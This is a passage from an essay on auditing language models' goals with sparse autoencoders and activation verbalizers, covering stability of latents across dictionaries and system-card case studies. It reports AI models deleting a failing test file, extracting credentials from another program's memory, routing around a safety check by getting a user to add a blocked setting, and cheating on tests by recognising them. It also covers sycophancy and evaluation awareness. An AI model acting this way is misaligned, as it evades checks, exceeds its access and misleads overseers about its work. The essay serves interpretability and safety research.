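where *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* shows how quickly the answer becomes less likely as the activation changes. If $g \cdot d$ is −0.5 and the activation is 2 units above average along *d*, the score is 1. If $g \cdot d$ is −5 but the activation is exactly average along *d*, the score is 0, even though strengthening the latent would have a large effect. The researchers subtract the score for a good answer to the same prompt, which removes whatever the two answers have in common.

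They applied this to a model with emergent misalignment and to another that, much like the flattering assistant, validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first for both. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The latent fires mostly on heated political arguments and produces aggressive, extreme answers, so the researchers called it "provocative".

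This result shows that the most influential latent can be far from any natural statement of a goal. An auditor who expected to find "approval" behind the undesirable validation would have been surprised. The model may still have been seeking approval, since extravagant agreement is one way to please someone.

The result also does not explain why "provocative" came first here when "toxic persona" came first in the earlier study. The method for choosing latents had changed, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say whether they used the same SAE or report repeating the experiment with a second one. OpenAI's later work, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes latents that suppress misalignment, so a list of the latents that drive bad behaviour is only part of the explanation.

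### Audits without a known problem

In all these studies the researchers already knew how the model misbehaved, which auditors usually don't. The closest test of the harder case is a 2025 exercise in which Marks and others asked teams to audit a model with a hidden objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify a problem they hadn't known about and to trace it to the model's training data. The SAEs helped the teams find where to look, and the training data then gave them evidence that didn't depend on how the SAE had divided up the activations. Wang and colleagues don't mention any check with a second dictionary.

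Developers have since brought SAEs into their own safety testing. Anthropic described one such use in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Its researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and selected latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They flagged training transcripts in which one of these latents fired unusually strongly. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be scored.

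The researchers had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Chalmers's distinction applies here because a latent for deception fires when a story contains a liar as well as when the model itself lies.

Another case shows that inferring an aim from a label can be misleading. An early version of the model lacked credentials it needed, so it tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired as it did so. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to continue, although it should have made the model search harder if the model had been aiming at risk. Weakening the latent made the model do the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the latent makes the model consider the risky action but also carries a negative association, which dominates when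 the latent is strong.

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in words. It can invent details, so the researchers look for ideas that it mentions repeatedly. In one session, a safety check stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to get the user to add it instead. Latents for secrecy and policy violations fired, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents showed that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong.

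The two methods gave different answers about whether the model was thinking of a grader. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, and the model deleted that test's file. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10 percent of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The SAE had active latents for knowingly breaking rules, but none for being graded. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. An auditor with only the SAE would have missed a possible motive for the deletion, although Anthropic didn't test whether thinking about the grader affected what the model did.

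Comparing an SAE with a verbalizer is a useful check because the two methods can fail in different ways. Anthropic does not report repeating these findings with a second SAE.

Later system cards make similar claims. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them, which is a claim about what the model represents. Anthropic describes the actions as serving the user's goals, so breaking the rules seems to be a side effect that the model recognises rather than a goal.

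An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. A score of 6 out of 10 or higher requires a link between the awareness and something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored that high. The scoring at least separates a concept that is present from one that the model acts on. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, which readers of the model's card need to know.

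### One grader in three dictionaries

An invented example shows which findings would still hold with a different dictionary. A coding model cheats on 40 percent of its tasks by writing programs that recognise the test questions and return the expected answers. Three auditors train SAEs on the same layer of the model.

Dictionary A has a latent for "approval from the grader", which fires whenever someone or something will grade the model's work. Dictionary B has three narrower latents, for passing automated tests, satisfying a human reviewer and getting a high score from an AI judge. Dictionary C has no latent specific to graders. Its "approval" and "test" latents both fire on a graded task, but "approval" also fires when an ordinary user is pleased, and "test" also fires on practice exercises that nobody marks.

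Suppose "approval" and "test" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the relevant part of the activation on a task with automated tests is (1, 1). Dictionary C rebuilds this with two latents, each at strength 1. Dictionary A uses one latent at strength 1.41 that points halfway between the two directions, and dictionary B uses its latent for automated tests in almost the same way. If the auditors subtract their latents' contributions, they all remove nearly the same vector. If cheating then falls from 40 to 5 percent, all three can report that the model has information about being graded and that removing it prevents most of the cheating.

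They will disagree about what else to expect if they each assume that their own dictionary divides the concepts as the model does.

| Experiment | Auditor with A expects | Auditor with B expects | Auditor with C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove what the active latents contribute | Less cheating | Less cheating | Less cheating |
| Train the model not to cheat for AI judges, then give it automated tests | Less cheating | As much cheating as before | Less cheating |
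| Show it a bad poem by a user who isn't grading it | Honest criticism | Honest criticism | Flattery |

Only the auditor with dictionary B would warn that a fix for one kind of grader may not work for another, and only the auditor with dictionary C would warn about ordinary users. These conflicts are of the serious kind, but the auditors can resolve them by running the last two experiments. An auditor who had only dictionary A might never think to run them.

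None of the auditors has yet shown that the model *wants* the grader's approval. It might want to do what the user asked and treat the tests as a description of the request. Removing the information about grading would reduce cheating in either case. An auditor could separate these explanations by telling the model that one test contains a mistake and that the user wants the correct answer. A model that wants the grader's approval should still give the answer that passes the test, while one that wants to do what the user asked should give the correct answer. The same latents could be active in both models, so the auditor would need this experiment even if one of the three dictionaries were provably unique.

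### Are goal concepts likely to be stable?

So far there is mostly indirect evidence on whether the latents that matter for goals would reappear in another dictionary, and it is mixed. Latents tend to be less stable across seeds if they are rare and more stable if they are abstract, and a concept such as "approval from the grader" may be both rare and abstract.

Rarity is probably the bigger problem, because abstract latents may appear to have an advantage partly because they are common, and a rare abstract concept wouldn't benefit from that. The SAE that seemed to have no latent for grading is consistent with this worry, but it is a single case.

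But the auditor's choice of text partly determines how rare a concept is. Suppose that "approval from the grader" is active on one token in a million in ordinary text, and on one in 10,000 in conversations with an assistant. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary text would get about 500 examples of the concept. If 30 percent of those tokens came from conversations instead, it would get more than 15,000. The comparison of four SAEs on Llama suggests that this kind of change helps. Many latents in the GPT-4o study also stay active over long stretches of a document, so even a character who appears in few documents can provide many examples.

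A simple, direct test would be to train a second SAE from another seed, look for a counterpart of "toxic persona", and check whether it fires on the same passages and has the same effect when strengthened. If the second SAE had no counterpart, strengthening the direction from the first would still change the model's behaviour as before, but an auditor would have less reason to call that direction one of the model's own concepts.

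### Useful latents and complete lists

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry an auditor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely.

On the pragmatic view, a latent is useful to an audit if it helps the auditor find something worth investigating. An auditor can use a latent to find suspicious transcripts without knowing whether it is generally reliable, because they will then check the model's behaviour and training data. If the latent turns out to be meaningless, the auditor has lost only a few hours. The "toxic persona" latent gave a warning before the behavioural test did, and it would have been just as useful if another SAE had split it into four latents.

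The ambitious view makes more sense when an auditor wants to claim that a model does *not* have a dangerous goal. That claim requires a complete list of the model's features, whereas one good latent can support a claim that a goal is present. Absorption and small dictionaries both leave gaps in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

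The pragmatic view is right about the audits researchers have done so far, because their best findings rest on experiments that don't require a unique dictionary. But it doesn't support concluding that a model has no bad goals. If an auditor searches one dictionary and finds no latent for pleasing the grader, we should become only slightly more confident that the model lacks that goal.

Disagreement among dictionaries can help an auditor search for a model's goals, because one dictionary may contain a latent that another lacks. If each of three dictionaries had an independent 30 percent chance of missing a concept, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because SAEs tend to miss the same rare directions, so an auditor would do better to vary the size, training text and method as well as the seed.

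Even a complete list of a model's concepts would not guarantee that an auditor had found all its goals. A model could pursue a harmful goal by combining concepts that are harmless individually. The same concepts can also express opposite instructions, since "kill" and "humans" appear in both an order to kill humans and a prohibition against it. The auditor would also have to know how the model combines its concepts, which combinations it treats as goals, and whether any goals affect its behavior without a corresponding latent.
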